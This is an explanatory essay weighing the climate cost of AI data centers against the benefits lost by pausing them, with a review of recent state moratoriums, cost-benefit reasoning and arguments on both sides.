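# Slowing AI Deployment to Limit Emissions: Weighing the Climate Cost Against the Forgone Benefits

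## What AI emits, and what slowing it would mean

Artificial intelligence runs in data centers, which draw electricity day and night, much of it still from coal and gas. Companies are building data centers so fast that some American politicians, residents and environmental groups want to halt construction until the power is clean, or at least until governments have worked out the consequences. Opponents of a halt answer that the world would lose far more from delaying AI than it would gain from the avoided warming. Others would let construction go ahead and charge the owners for their emissions.

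Part of the disagreement is physical, about how many tonnes of carbon dioxide a halt would actually keep out of the air. The rest is about value, meaning how much harm each tonne does and how much AI is worth to the people who would have to wait for it.

### How a question to a chatbot becomes carbon dioxide

When someone asks a chatbot a question, specialized chips in a data center compute the answer. Almost all the electricity the chips use becomes heat, which fans, pumps and chillers remove. The servers use most of the power, and this cooling adds to it, as Randolph (2026) explains in *Why New York State put giant data centers on hold*.

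Most data centers buy their power from the grid. When demand on a grid rises, some power plant has to produce more, and the added emissions depend on which one. A gas or coal plant burns more fuel, while a nuclear plant or wind farm emits almost nothing. The same answer from the same model can therefore cause very different emissions in different places. Economists call the extra emissions from one more unit of demand marginal emissions, and these can differ considerably from the grid's average.

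Some developers do not wait for the grid. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy use, describes in its 2026 study *Key Questions on Energy and AI* how American companies that face slow grid connections are turning to gas generators on their own sites. It thinks 15 to 27 gigawatts of such plant may power data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. (A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.)

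AI uses electricity to train models as well as to answer questions, and training can keep thousands of chips busy for weeks or months. Making the chips and servers and building the data centers also produces emissions, before the data centers start running and often in other countries. The IEA compares data center emissions with those of the electricity sector, so its figures don't include the carbon from manufacturing.

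Emissions per question are a poor guide to the total. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours (TWh, a billion kilowatt-hours) a year, under 1 percent of what data centers use now. But video generation, step-by-step reasoning and agents that work through long tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than a short text answer, and people are using them more. So far, growth in the number of users and the size of each job has outweighed the efficiency gains, so total energy use has risen.

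### How much electricity, how much carbon, and how much of it is AI

The IEA estimates that data centers worldwide used 485 TWh in 2025, and its central projection for 2030 is about 950 TWh, around 3 percent of the world's electricity demand. Data centers' consumption grew 17 percent in 2025, while total electricity demand grew 3 percent, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Shortages of chips, turbines and grid connections make much faster growth before 2030 unlikely. The agency sees more potential for consumption to exceed its projection after 2030.

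In the same projections, emissions reach about 350 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2035, about 2 percent of the electricity sector's total. That is double the present level, which must then be near 175 million tonnes. Electricity use doubles in five years, while emissions take about ten years to double, so unless demand stalls after 2030, emissions per unit of electricity fall in these projections.

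These figures cover every data center, including those that stream films and hold bank records, so counting the whole 350 million tonnes as AI's emissions overstates them. The IEA's growth rates for "AI-focused" centers put an upper limit on those centers' share. Their consumption rose 50 percent in 2025, so a third of that year's use was new. All data centers together added about 70 TWh. If ordinary centers did not shrink, the AI-focused ones added at most 70 TWh and so used at most about 210 TWh, a little over two fifths of the total. The IEA expects their consumption to triple by 2030, which would bring it to at most about 630 TWh out of 950, or two thirds. The true shares are probably lower, since ordinary centers were presumably growing too. These shares also leave out the AI that runs in ordinary centers.

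The global figures also allow a rough estimate of a single data center's emissions. Dividing 175 million tonnes by 485 TWh gives about 0.36 tonnes per megawatt-hour. A center that drew 50 megawatts continuously for a year would use 438,000 megawatt-hours and, at that average rate, emit about 160,000 tonnes. A real 50-megawatt center would probably emit less in its first years, because operators tend to request a larger connection than they need and install servers gradually.

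Both sides can find support in these figures. Two percent of one sector's emissions is small, but a source that doubles in a decade matters when most climate plans need total emissions to fall.

### What counts as a slowdown

A slowdown is any policy that makes AI arrive later, or on a smaller scale, than it otherwise would. The bluntest form is a ban, which permanently forbids new data centers in a place. A pause, or moratorium, stops them for a fixed time or until some event, such as the end of a study. A cap lets companies build up to a total, which could be set in megawatts or tonnes of emissions. Permit conditions allow a project if it meets certain terms, such as paying for new clean power. Taxing projects or withdrawing a subsidy still allows them but makes them more expensive.

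Several states began by limiting subsidies. Oregon has made new data centers ineligible for property tax breaks under one of its incentive programs until after the 2027 legislative session, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Oregon Law Impacts Data Center Development Statewide* (2026). Illinois and Ohio have also paused tax incentives, according to Insurance Journal's *Illinois Joins Ohio in Ordering Pause on Data Center Tax Credits* (2026). A company that loses a tax break may build anyway or build in the next state, so the resulting slowdown could range from none to substantial.

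Most of the outright restrictions are local. More than 530 local laws now ban or restrict data centers, according to a count by the news outlet Heatmap cited in Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* The same brief calls moratoriums "a blunt policy instrument" and warns against treating them all alike. They can also be short-lived. Hill County, Texas, adopted a one-year pause in May 2026 and dropped it within weeks, after a developer sued, arguing that the county had no power to impose it (Texas Public Radio, *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements*, 2026).

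### The pauses so far

The most ambitious proposal in the United States is a bill in Congress from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez for a federal moratorium on new AI data centers. It has not become law.

Maine nearly became the first state with a data center pause. Its legislature passed one in 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it didn't exempt a project with strong local support, according to Tom's Hardware's *New York enacts one-year data center ban*.

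That left New York to go first. In May Governor Kathy Hochul was still ruling out "a flat-out moratorium", but two months later she ordered one, and by autumn it was a centerpiece of her reelection campaign, according to Campbell (2026), in *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause*. Her July 14 order pauses only certain state environmental permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more, for up to a year, while the state studies their effects. Applications the state had already judged complete can proceed, and so can local permits, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). The order also directs regulators to consider making data centers pay toward the grid and new clean power, so permit conditions may replace the pause.

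In June, New York's legislature passed a bill that would go further than the state's current pause. It would impose a one-year moratorium on permits for data centers above 20 megawatts and renewable-energy requirements starting at 5 megawatts. *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026) reports that the bill was on its way to Governor Hochul on December 2, when supporters rallied for her signature. One of the groups behind the rally accuses Hochul of rushing the state's study, whose completion would end the pause.

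Texas froze far more on paper. On August 3 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center waiting to connect to the state's main grid and halted approvals until it was complete. Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) puts the requests for new power at 474 gigawatts, about 90 percent of it for data centers. Running nonstop, that much capacity would use nearly eight times as much electricity as all the world's data centers did in 2025. Most of it will never be built, even without a freeze, so the size of the queue is a bad measure of what a freeze prevents. The grid operator expected to finish the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*). By November 18 the state's environmental regulators, whose permits are separate from grid connections, were reviewing data center applications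 again (Rains, 2026, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*).

After Oregon acted on the tax breaks, Governor Tina Kotek suspended requests to use state land for data centers until July 2027. In October she also asked the state's environmental regulator to pause permits. DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* describes the result as a de facto moratorium. The same month, a Virginia senator proposed a three-year statewide pause.

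Officials seldom give carbon as their main reason. Abbott was responding to the load on the grid, and Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois was responding to utility bills. New York's study covers energy demand, air quality, water and noise. A pause meant to protect electricity customers may also cut emissions, or it may send the same servers to a dirtier grid elsewhere.

### When a slowdown is worth it

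Any of these policies is worth adopting if the damage it avoids exceeds the net surplus it gives up.

The damage in question is external, meaning the pollution harms people other than the buyer and seller, and the price doesn't include that harm. A farmer who loses a crop to a hotter summer, for example, had no part in the deal between an AI company and its customers, and the price of the service doesn't reflect the loss.

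Net surplus is what a project is worth to its users and owners, minus the labor, capital and energy it uses, before counting pollution. Suppose a data center costs $900 million to build and run over its life, and its services are worth $1 billion to the people who get them. The net surplus is $100 million. If a pause stops the project, the engineers and money can go to other projects. So the capital spending of the five largest technology companies, which passed $400 billion in 2025, doesn't measure what a pause would lose.

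Forgone benefit is the net value to society that is lost because AI arrives later or on a smaller scale. For a single data center it is mostly the net surplus. Where a project would also have helped outsiders, say by speeding up a drug that other firms then copy, that gain belongs on the same side of the scale. In symbols close to words:

tonnes avoided × damage per tonne + other external damage avoided > net surplus forgone

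The 50-megawatt center described above emits 160,000 tonnes a year. If each tonne does $100 of harm, a round number used for simplicity, stopping the center would avoid $16 million of climate damage a year. If nothing else changes, stopping it is worthwhile only when its net surplus is below $16 million a year, or about $36 for each megawatt-hour it uses.

Every term in the test is open to dispute. The tonnes avoided depend on which power plants would have served the center, whether its owner builds somewhere else instead, and whether the pause cancels the project or only delays it. Published estimates of the social cost of carbon, which is the damage per tonne, differ widely. Local air pollution and water use add to the damage. The net surplus is the hardest term to observe, because companies do not publish it and much of it goes to users. The answer also depends on the discount rate, the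 yearly rate at which future gains and losses count for less than present ones. This rate matters because a tonne emitted now does harm for centuries, while delaying a data center immediately deprives users of its benefits.

Legislatures are deciding about the next data centers, not whether to have any at all, so comparing AI's total harm with its total benefit doesn't settle the question they face. At $100 a tonne, the IEA's 350 million tonnes would do $35 billion of harm a year, far less than the trillions some people expect AI to add to the world economy. But those totals don't show whether the benefits of additional data centers would exceed the harm from their emissions.

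A group of data centers can do more good than harm even if one of them does not. In a hypothetical group of ten, nine centers each have a net surplus of $200 million a year, the tenth has $5 million, and each does $16 million of harm a year. The group's combined surplus of $1,805 million far exceeds its $160 million of harm, but the tenth center leaves the world $11 million a year worse off. Conversely, if ten centers on a coal-heavy grid together did more harm than good, an eleventh with its own new nuclear plant could still be well worth building.

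Stopping only the tenth center would be a gain, but stopping all ten to block it would avoid $160 million of harm and give up $1.8 billion in benefits. New York's order sorts projects by size and by how far their paperwork had progressed in July, and neither criterion helps much in identifying the tenth center.

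## The case for a pause

Supporters of a pause respond to the problem of the tenth center by arguing that nobody can identify it yet, because AI companies don't publish the necessary figures. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, an advocacy group in the American Southeast, uses AI tools itself and reports real benefits from them, but says no one can weigh those benefits against the risks until the companies disclose more. In August 2026, Smith's *4 Reasons the Southeast Should Pause the Data Center Gold Rush* called on the group's behalf for an 18-month pause on new large data centers in five states.

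Other campaigners want a pause with no fixed end. The climate group 350.org would lift one only when new centers run on additional, round-the-clock renewable power, pay for the infrastructure they need and give their neighbors cheaper electricity, according to *350.org US calls for moratorium on new data centers* (2026). Food & Water Watch's *The Urgent Case Against Data Centers* (2026) makes the broadest demand, calling for no new or expanded centers until there are rules for their pollution and for AI's effects on jobs, copyright, children and democracy. More than 520 organizations, including Greenpeace, have asked Congress for a nationwide halt, according to Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026).

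### The campaigners' argument

The climate case for a pause starts with gas plants, which last 30 to 40 years. According to the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, utilities in the Southeast plan to add more than 20,000 megawatts of gas plants by 2040, and Georgia Power intends to bill its customers for its share until 2075. The group argues that the region loses either way. If AI succeeds, the region will have committed to gas before it had time to arrange anything cleaner. If the boom collapses, the plants will remain and households will still be paying for them.

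That is true of electricity bills but not of carbon, because a gas plant with no customers costs money but emits nothing. The group also cites a study that gives utilities' data center forecasts about a 0.2 percent chance of coming true. The less of that demand appears, the less the plants will run, unless utilities use them in place of something cleaner. A collapse would therefore be the worst outcome for the households paying for the plants, but probably better for the climate.

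Campaigners also argue that the emissions cannot be reversed. Third Act, a group of older climate activists that signed the letter to Congress, wants time "to get it right before irreparable harm is done." Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, and machines that remove it are expensive and few. Nelder (2026), in *NN#3*, an essay by an energy journalist, treats the many news stories about carbon capture as part of the AI hype. In a later essay, Nelder (2026), in *TT#15*, cites a Bloomberg estimate that 99 gas plants planned for American data center sites would emit 318 million tonnes a year. That is about as much as the IEA projects for all the world's data centers in 2035, so either developers will build only a fraction of these plants or the IEA's projection is far too low. Nelder accepts that many of the projects will not be built.

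Campaigners weigh this harm against benefits that they consider doubtful. In February 2026, the climate writer Bill McKibben wrote in *My native intelligence considers AI data centers* that AI's usefulness was still a very open question. He cited the researcher Gary Marcus, who thought that language models might be near the limit of their abilities. Models have since improved quickly, which is strong evidence against Marcus's view. McKibben also doubted that AI companies would ever earn back what they were spending, and that remains unsettled. But investors can lose money on a technology that is very useful to everyone else, so their losses would not show that the forgone benefit is small.

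The campaigners also object that the gains go to a few people. Food & Water Watch points out that seven of the world's ten richest people lead American technology companies, and calculates that Virginia's data centers created one permanent job for every $54 million invested. The jobs figure is a fair reply to politicians who promise jobs, but it does little to show whether a center is worth building, because net surplus counts labor as a cost and a center that needs few workers is cheaper to run. The fortunes are better evidence that the gains are concentrated, but they leave out what users gain, which is spread thinly over many people. Someone who cares less about a dollar for a billionaire than a dollar for a poor family can reasonably give less weight to the owners' gains, but the users' gains would still count.

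The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy reports that the construction boom needs about $2 trillion a year in new revenue by 2030, and argues that the money can come only from replacing paid workers. If it doesn't come, the companies' debts could cause a financial crisis. The group counts both the job losses and the possible crisis as reasons not to build. But software that can do the work of millions of employees also produces a great deal, so the forgone benefit could be very large. The people who lose their jobs may be much worse off, which is a reason to compensate them or to slow the change.

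Another argument for a pause is that many of the people affected by AI's expansion never consented to it. Public officials in most Virginia localities with data centers have signed secrecy agreements, so residents often learn of a project too late to influence it. Climate damage also affects people in other countries and people not yet born. Nelder objects that a handful of technology companies pushed AI on everyone else, and that journalists now ask only how to accommodate it. The lack of consent is a strong argument for telling the public more and making polluters pay. It is a weaker argument for a pause, which would also impose losses on people whom nobody asked, such as a patient abroad whose treatment arrives later.

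Finally, a pause gives governments time to write rules while they can still refuse projects. Once a utility has signed a contract and started building, a state has much less bargaining power. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy would use its 18-month pause to end the secrecy agreements, limit pollution and noise, make data centers pay for the power plants they need, and require companies to disclose the energy and water used by each type of computing. 350.org's model letter to senators, *Tell Congress* (2026), also asks for time to consider the risks to communities and the climate.

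The campaigners differ over which rules would be enough to end the pause. If society decides it wants data centers, McKibben would let them go ahead as long as they bring their own new clean energy. *Will the Data Center Boom Make the Climate Go Bust* (2026) rejects that solution because the wind and solar farms built for data centers would do nothing to clean up the rest of the economy.

### The value of waiting

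Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher set out a formal version of the argument for buying time in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They consider a tract of wild land that someone could develop now or leave alone. Nobody can restore the land after developing it, but land left wild today can still be developed later. If people will know more by then about what each use is worth, leaving the land alone has an extra value, because it lets them act on what they learn. A comparison that treats the decision as now or never omits this value. The result holds even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks.

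Suppose a data center and its gas plant are equally likely to produce a gain of 10 or a loss of 6, and nobody can undo the loss once they are running. Waiting a year reduces the gain by 1 because the benefits start later.

| Choice | If the project is good | If the project is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 10 | −6 | 2 |
| Wait, learn which it is, then decide | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then build | 9 | −6 | 1.5 |

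Building now is worth 2 on average, so a government that had to choose today between building and never building should build. But waiting is worth 4.5 if the government learns during the year which kind of project it has, because it then builds only the good one. If it learns nothing, it faces the same uncertainty with a smaller expected payoff of 1.5. The difference of 3 is the option value of waiting, which comes entirely from learning.

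If the pause has only some chance of revealing the answer, its value lies between 1.5 and 4.5, and it beats building now as long as that chance is better than one in six. If the pause is certain to reveal the answer, waiting is better unless the year's delay takes away more than 6 of the 10. These wide margins explain why a pause can make sense even for someone who expects most data centers to be worth building.

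The advantage of waiting depends on the odds and on the loss being permanent. If the project has more than about an 86 percent chance of being good, building now is better even when a year's wait would reveal whether it is good, because waiting usually loses 1 and rarely prevents a loss. If the owner could close a bad project after losing 1 instead of 6, building now would be worth 4.5, the same as waiting.

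Irreversibility alone doesn't strengthen the case for a pause. The $16 million of yearly climate damage from the 50-megawatt center already includes all the harm its carbon will do over the centuries, so adding more because the harm is permanent would count it twice. But the Arrow and Fisher argument does give a reason to wait when better information is coming and could change the decision.

### Would a pause produce the learning?

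Some of what governments don't know is hard to learn in 18 months. Estimates of the damage from a tonne of carbon have been disputed for decades, and another year of study is unlikely to settle them. The value of AI in 2040 will become clear mainly as people use it. A county that pauses can watch what happens in places that keep building, but a worldwide pause would cut off much of that evidence.

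Other questions are much easier to answer. McKibben cites an estimate that data center developers request five to ten times as many grid connections as they will use. A regulator can find out which requests are serious by asking for contracts, deposits and proof of land, so Texas's audit of its queue is a good example of a pause aimed at a question that can be answered. But the freeze also interrupted one source of that information. According to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, it suspended Batch Zero, the grid operator's existing process for sorting the requests.

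New York's pause is mainly meant to give the state time to write rules. In WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, Governor Hochul promised a regulatory framework within a year to protect electricity customers and the environment. The state probably did not need to stop issuing permits to write one. Pennsylvania enacted what its governor called the strictest guardrails in the nation without a statewide pause, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). 350.org has already published its conditions, and a state that agreed with them could write them into permits now. In such a case, a pause would give the state bargaining power and avoid emissions while officials negotiate. Those are real advantages, but they are separate from the option value of waiting.

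A pause also makes sense only if it can end in approval. Groton, Connecticut, passed a one-year moratorium on data centers larger than 5,000 square feet and later banned those larger than 12,500 square feet, according to the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. The town may have learned that it didn't want large centers. But a government that would refuse every project regardless of what it learned gets 0 in the example above, compared with 2 for building at once. Food & Water Watch's conditions carry a similar risk, since Congress could take many years to agree on rules for AI's effects on jobs and democracy.

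### Whether lost time on AI can be recovered

In the Arrow and Fisher argument, waiting keeps every option open. For AI this is only partly true. A data center postponed by a year can still open, but the services it would have provided that year are lost. For most uses the loss is modest, because people only have to use a worse assistant for another year. But if AI would have helped produce a drug a year sooner, the lives the drug would have saved in that year are a permanent loss, just as the harm from a tonne of carbon is permanent.

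In the example, the cost of 1 stands for all of this, and the case for waiting holds until that cost exceeds 6. Opponents therefore have to show that the cost of lost time is high, not only that the time can't be recovered, and campaigners can't assume the cost is low just because a pause is temporary.

The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy argues that if the AI race will be over in 18 months, as companies claim, an 18-month pause is hardly unreasonable. But if the companies are right, the pause would make the region miss the race entirely. The group must therefore mean that the companies are exaggerating the urgency, in which case a delay would do little harm. That may well be true, but it needs evidence about what AI will do in the next few years, and the group's argument about timing includes none.

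### An objection from the left

Some people who share the campaigners' worries about wealth and power think a pause is the wrong tool. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* calls a moratorium "a terrible idea" that would probably concentrate wealth further, and argues that it would not bring democratic control over how AI develops. A halt to new data centers could concentrate wealth by making computing scarcer, which would let the companies that own existing centers charge more for it.

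Events so far give the point about democracy some support. The statewide halts in New York and Texas came from governors' executive orders, which a governor can lift as easily as issue. A pause determines whether construction goes ahead this year, but it doesn't determine what companies may do with the AI they already have, or give workers and residents a say in those decisions. Campaigners can answer that companies will negotiate only when they need something, and permits are one of the few things they need from the public. But then a pause is useful only to a government that knows what it wants to ask for.

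Tsui and Martin (2026) observe in *The earthly limits of data centre resistance* that companies might one day put data centers in space, where their noise and water use would not affect neighbors. Campaigns that rely on local harm would then be weaker, but objections about who controls AI would still apply.

Data center moratoriums could also hurt the climate movement by helping people who want to block solar and wind farms in the same way. When a Heatmap interviewer asked an advocate of moratoriums about this, the advocate answered that officials must take care not to halt clean energy inadvertently. Such care would not stop a county that wanted to halt it on purpose.

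## The case for building without delay

Most opponents of a pause accept the campaigners' emissions figures but interpret them differently. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who teaches the subject online, argues in *Data Centers Are Easier on the Environment Than You Might Think* (2026) that blocking new centers would do the environment more harm than good. The writer Andy Masley has spent two years comparing AI's energy and water use with that of ordinary activities, and thinks the alarm is out of proportion. Writing for the free-market site Truth on the Market, Depp (2026) argues in *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* that officials know too little to halt an industry wisely.

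Supporters of building without delay argue that data centers cause a small share of the world's emissions and produce more value per tonne emitted than most other uses of energy. If one place blocks a project, they argue, it will move to another, perhaps with dirtier power. They add that delay means lost lives and income as well as lost profit, and that AI may help to cut emissions elsewhere.

### A small share of a large problem

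Masley estimates in *Do data centers only seem bad for the climate* that all data centers produced 0.48 percent of global emissions in 2024, and points out that paper production emits more without attracting much anger. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie puts data center emissions at 0.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, compared with 2.3 billion from cement and 3.5 billion from steel. The credit insurer Allianz Trade includes emissions from more than electricity in *Code, carbon, kilowatts* and estimates 286 million tonnes, which is still under 1 percent of the world total.

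Masley thinks data centers look bad, and so attract anger, because they gather the computing of a great many people into one conspicuous building. In Masley's thought experiment, Americans send all their food to a single national microwave. It uses about as much electricity as Seattle, and people call it a scandal and go back to their ovens. The ovens emit roughly ten times as much, but nobody notices because the emissions are spread over millions of kitchens.

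The microwave comparison is a good answer to anyone shocked by the size of a single data center, but it doesn't show that governments should exempt small sources of emissions. If two hundred sources each caused half a percent of emissions, all of them could claim the same exemption, and emissions would never fall. Öko-Institut's *Climate Divide Data Centers* puts data centers' 2025 emissions at 170 million tonnes or more. That is more than the whole German transport sector emits, and few people think that sector is too small for climate policy.

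When a reader raised a similar objection, Masley replied that he wants governments to cut emissions wherever they can do so most and fastest. That rule is sensible for a campaigner with limited time, but a state deciding on a permit can also close coal plants, and the test of whether a slowdown is worthwhile doesn't include a source's share of world emissions.

Data center emissions are also growing faster than those from cement and steel, as Wood Mackenzie notes. Masley answers that data center emissions will peak in 2030, but he relies on an earlier IEA forecast, and the agency's 2026 projections put them at about twice today's level in 2035. In a later interview, *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually* (Bateman and Masley, 2026), he adds that all emissions are new, including those from an old car. The age of the source indeed makes no difference to the climate, but it does affect the cost of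 avoiding the emissions, because canceling a data center before it is built saves the cost of construction.

### Value per tonne

Masley also asks how much a product with a billion weekly users should be allowed to emit. He gives no figure, but doesn't think the answer is zero. One approach is to compare activities by the value they produce per tonne of emissions.

*Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (Muller, 2026) matched about 2,800 American data centers with the emissions of their regional grids. It valued their greenhouse gases at $20 billion a year, using $190 a tonne, which implies about 105 million tonnes. The data processing and hosting industry added $544 billion to American GDP in 2024, or roughly $5,200 for each tonne.

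*Global Outlook for Air Transport* (2026), from the airlines' trade association IATA, forecasts that airlines will burn 104 billion gallons of fuel this year, which produces about a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. IATA's *Profits and Margins to Shrink in 2026* (2026) forecasts revenue of $1.17 trillion, or about $1,200 a tonne. That figure overstates flying's contribution to GDP, because revenue includes what airlines pay other companies for fuel. Subtracting the fuel bill alone lowers it to about $800.

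So if a government wanted to avoid a million tonnes by shrinking one of these industries evenly, the economy would lose about $5.2 billion of output from data centers or less than $1.2 billion from airlines. This is a strong argument for cutting other industries first, but the data center figure is rough. It isn't limited to AI, and it includes the work of programmers in offices far from any server. California, for example, produces 37 percent of the industry's GDP and only 2 percent of its pollution damage. GDP also counts wages, which net surplus subtracts. But GDP leaves out whatever users gain beyond the price they pay, so the true value per tonne could be higher.

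Some people will reject any such figure because they think AI is worthless or harmful. Masley compares them to Catholic environmentalists who learn that Protestant churches waste energy and demand their closure, when their real objection is religious. He would rather people argued openly about whether AI is good. That is fair, but it applies to his own side too. AI's billion users find it worth using at today's price, which is often nothing, but that doesn't show how much they value it.

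### The last data center built

The more serious weakness of the $5,200 figure is that it is an average, while a pause stops only additional data centers. CRA's *The economics behind data center growth* (2025) treats computing power like any other good. The consultancy expects building to eventually bring the value of one more unit down to its cost. The last center built will then have almost no net surplus, so even modest climate damage, which its owner doesn't pay for, will make it a loss to the world.

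At the industry's average value per tonne, the 50-megawatt center that emits 160,000 tonnes a year would produce more than $800 million of output a year, far more than the $16 million of climate damage it causes. But if the center is only just worth building before climate damage is counted, nearly all of that $800 million pays for its staff, chips and buildings. Its surplus is then close to zero, and the climate damage exceeds it.

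Supporters can reply, with good reason, that the market has not yet reached that point. Chips, turbines and grid connections are all scarce, so companies have reason to use what they can get for their most valuable work. The centers under construction may therefore produce benefits well above their costs. How long that lasts depends on how soon the shortages end and whether the companies have forecast demand correctly.

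The national average in Muller's data hides large differences among data centers. In his sample, 121 cryptocurrency mines use 20 percent of the electricity and cause a quarter of the damage, so anyone who cites AI's benefits to defend data centers in general is also defending these mines. Nationally, the pollution damage is about 5 percent of the industry's GDP, but in North Dakota it is more than five times the industry's GDP. That ratio probably exaggerates the problem, since a server in North Dakota may be working for a company that earns its revenue in California. Even so, the national figure is a weak reason to approve every project.

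The best-known economic comparisons also use totals. In *Power Hungry*, a 2025 working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Bogmans, Gomez-Gonzalez and colleagues simulated the growth of data centers up to 2030 and found that it would raise global emissions by 1.2 percent under current policies. They put the harm from the extra 1.3 to 1.7 billion tonnes at $51 billion to $66 billion and called it minor compared with AI's expected economic gains. Their estimate assumes $39 of harm per tonne, far less than many economists would use, according to Axios' *IMF study shows concern — but not panic — over AI's climate toll* (2025). At Muller's $190 per tonne, the harm would be roughly $250 billion to $320 billion, or about 0.3 percent of one year's world output. Muller also finds that the damage from AI is small compared with its likely productivity gains. Because these studies compare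 totals, they provide little evidence about the benefits and harms of the next hundred data centers.

### Where the work would go instead

Ng's claim that a halt would hurt the environment depends on how much of the computing would move to less efficient sites. The leading large data centers draw at most 1.2 units of electricity for each unit that reaches the computers, while a company's own server room typically draws 1.5 to 1.8. The same work therefore takes 25 to 50 percent more electricity in the server room. But if the power is equally clean, blocking a large center raises emissions only if at least two thirds of its work, and possibly four fifths, moves to such rooms. That is unlikely for AI, because large models need thousands of specialized chips working together. Ng concedes that less computing would mean less carbon.

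He also says that the biggest operators use far more renewable energy than company server rooms do. But Wood Mackenzie finds that the electricity used by American data centers emits 48 percent more carbon per unit than the national grid average.

Depp argues that a local ban does not remove the demand for computing, so the facility "simply goes elsewhere", taking its investment and tax revenue with it. Some supporters of a moratorium agree that projects relocate. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* describes one that moved across the state line after meeting opposition in Memphis, and concludes that the halt should be national.

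A national halt could still push projects abroad. The same computing job can emit up to 24 times more on one country's grid than on another's, according to Allianz Trade. A kilowatt-hour of electricity produces 384 grams of carbon dioxide in the United States, 526 in China and more than 600 in India, Indonesia and Malaysia, but under 30 in Norway and Sweden. Moving a project out of the United States could therefore increase its emissions by half or eliminate nearly all of them.

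Data center construction in the United States shows little sign of shifting toward dirtier grids. *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion* (Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber, 2026) attributes about 97 percent of the projected growth in data center pollution from 2024 to 2030 to growth in computing and about 3 percent to changes in where companies build. The study covers announced plans, not companies' reactions to bans, so it doesn't rule out leakage. It does suggest that the amount of building matters much more than its location, which supports the campaigners.

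### What delay costs

Depp borrows from the nineteenth-century economist Frédéric Bastiat, who contrasted a policy's visible effects with its unseen ones. Residents can see a proposed building and a higher electricity bill, but not the canceled investment, the worker who never receives training or the invention delayed by scarce computing.

Jacqueline Cartier, a corporate and legislative strategist, argues in the Washington Examiner's *Stalling on AI helps China. Unchecked growth shifts the bill to families* (2026) that people see AI's costs itemized but don't see that its benefits come from AI. A retiree who has never used a chatbot may have had AI read her scan and protect her credit card. American regulators have authorized 1,524 medical devices that use AI, 333 of them in 2025. Cartier also warns that delay would hand the technology to China, though she wants binding conditions on developers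 as well. *The World Needs More Data Centers, Not Fewer*, a post on the law firm Holland & Hart's blog, goes further and describes a future in which AI cures diseases and lifts billions of people out of poverty.

The devices already in hospitals would keep working during a pause on new data centers, so patients would not lose their benefits. But they give some evidence of what the next few years might bring, and so of what patients could lose by a delay. Cartier also cites the IEA's estimate that wide adoption of existing AI tools could avoid 1.4 billion tonnes of emissions by 2035, though those savings depend mainly on factories, utilities and transport companies.

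The evidence on local income is firmer. Marginal Revolution's *Data centers are good* (2026) presents a study by Alvarez, Argente, Chow and Van Patten, who compared American counties. To separate the effect of data centers from the conditions that attracted them, they used older features of each county, such as its distance from long-haul fiber cables. Data centers raised employment, wages, house prices and electricity prices. Some of the gains may have come at the expense of other counties, which a comparison between counties can't easily detect. In Loudoun County, Virginia, which has more data center capacity than anywhere else, Masley puts data center tax revenue at about $1.3 billion a year, around half the county's total.

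Depp thinks delay also destroys information, which contradicts the argument for waiting to learn. When electricity prices are high or queues are long, developers use less, pay for new supply, shift work to quieter hours or give up, and the rest of the industry learns from each response. A freeze, he writes, "reveals nothing about which projects are genuine." He is probably right about power and land. But prices can't guide developers on emissions where carbon has no price, and most American states don't charge for it. Companies left to experiment will learn to save money and time, and will cut emissions only when that is cheaper.

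### The people who lose

Even if all the premises held, a net gain for the world would not benefit everyone. Matthew Yglesias, in the newsletter Slow Boring, thinks a valuable new use of electricity should push emissions up, but adds that AI does nothing for polar bears or coral reefs. The IMF expects some countries to gain far more than others, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI economic gains likely to outweigh emissions cost, says IMF* (2025). Masley accepts that Elon Musk's data center in Memphis added unacceptable air pollution to poor, already overburdened neighborhoods, and that gas turbines in Ashburn, Virginia, have made life miserable for people nearby. He thinks such cases are rare and that better regulation would prevent them.

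Depp argues that politics favors those who lose from a project, because angry neighbors attend hearings while future beneficiaries don't know they have anything at stake. That may be true of noise, but the opposite is true of carbon. The people warming will harm live in every country, and many are not yet born, so they are even less likely than future users of AI to attend a hearing in Pennsylvania.

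A project with a large surplus could compensate everyone it harms. In the hypothetical group of ten centers, each of the nine valuable ones could pay for its $16 million of damage and keep $184 million a year. The case for building doesn't require the owners to do so. Depp wants developers to pay the costs they impose on the grid, though, and applying the same principle to carbon would make them pay for the warming too.

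## The case for charging for emissions instead

If a government charged data centers for their carbon emissions, officials wouldn't need to work out which ones do more harm than good, because a center worth less than the damage it does would lose money. The journalist Matthew Yglesias proposes such a tax in Slow Boring. *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, also favors letting construction continue under stricter rules, though it focuses more on disclosure and electricity bills than on carbon.

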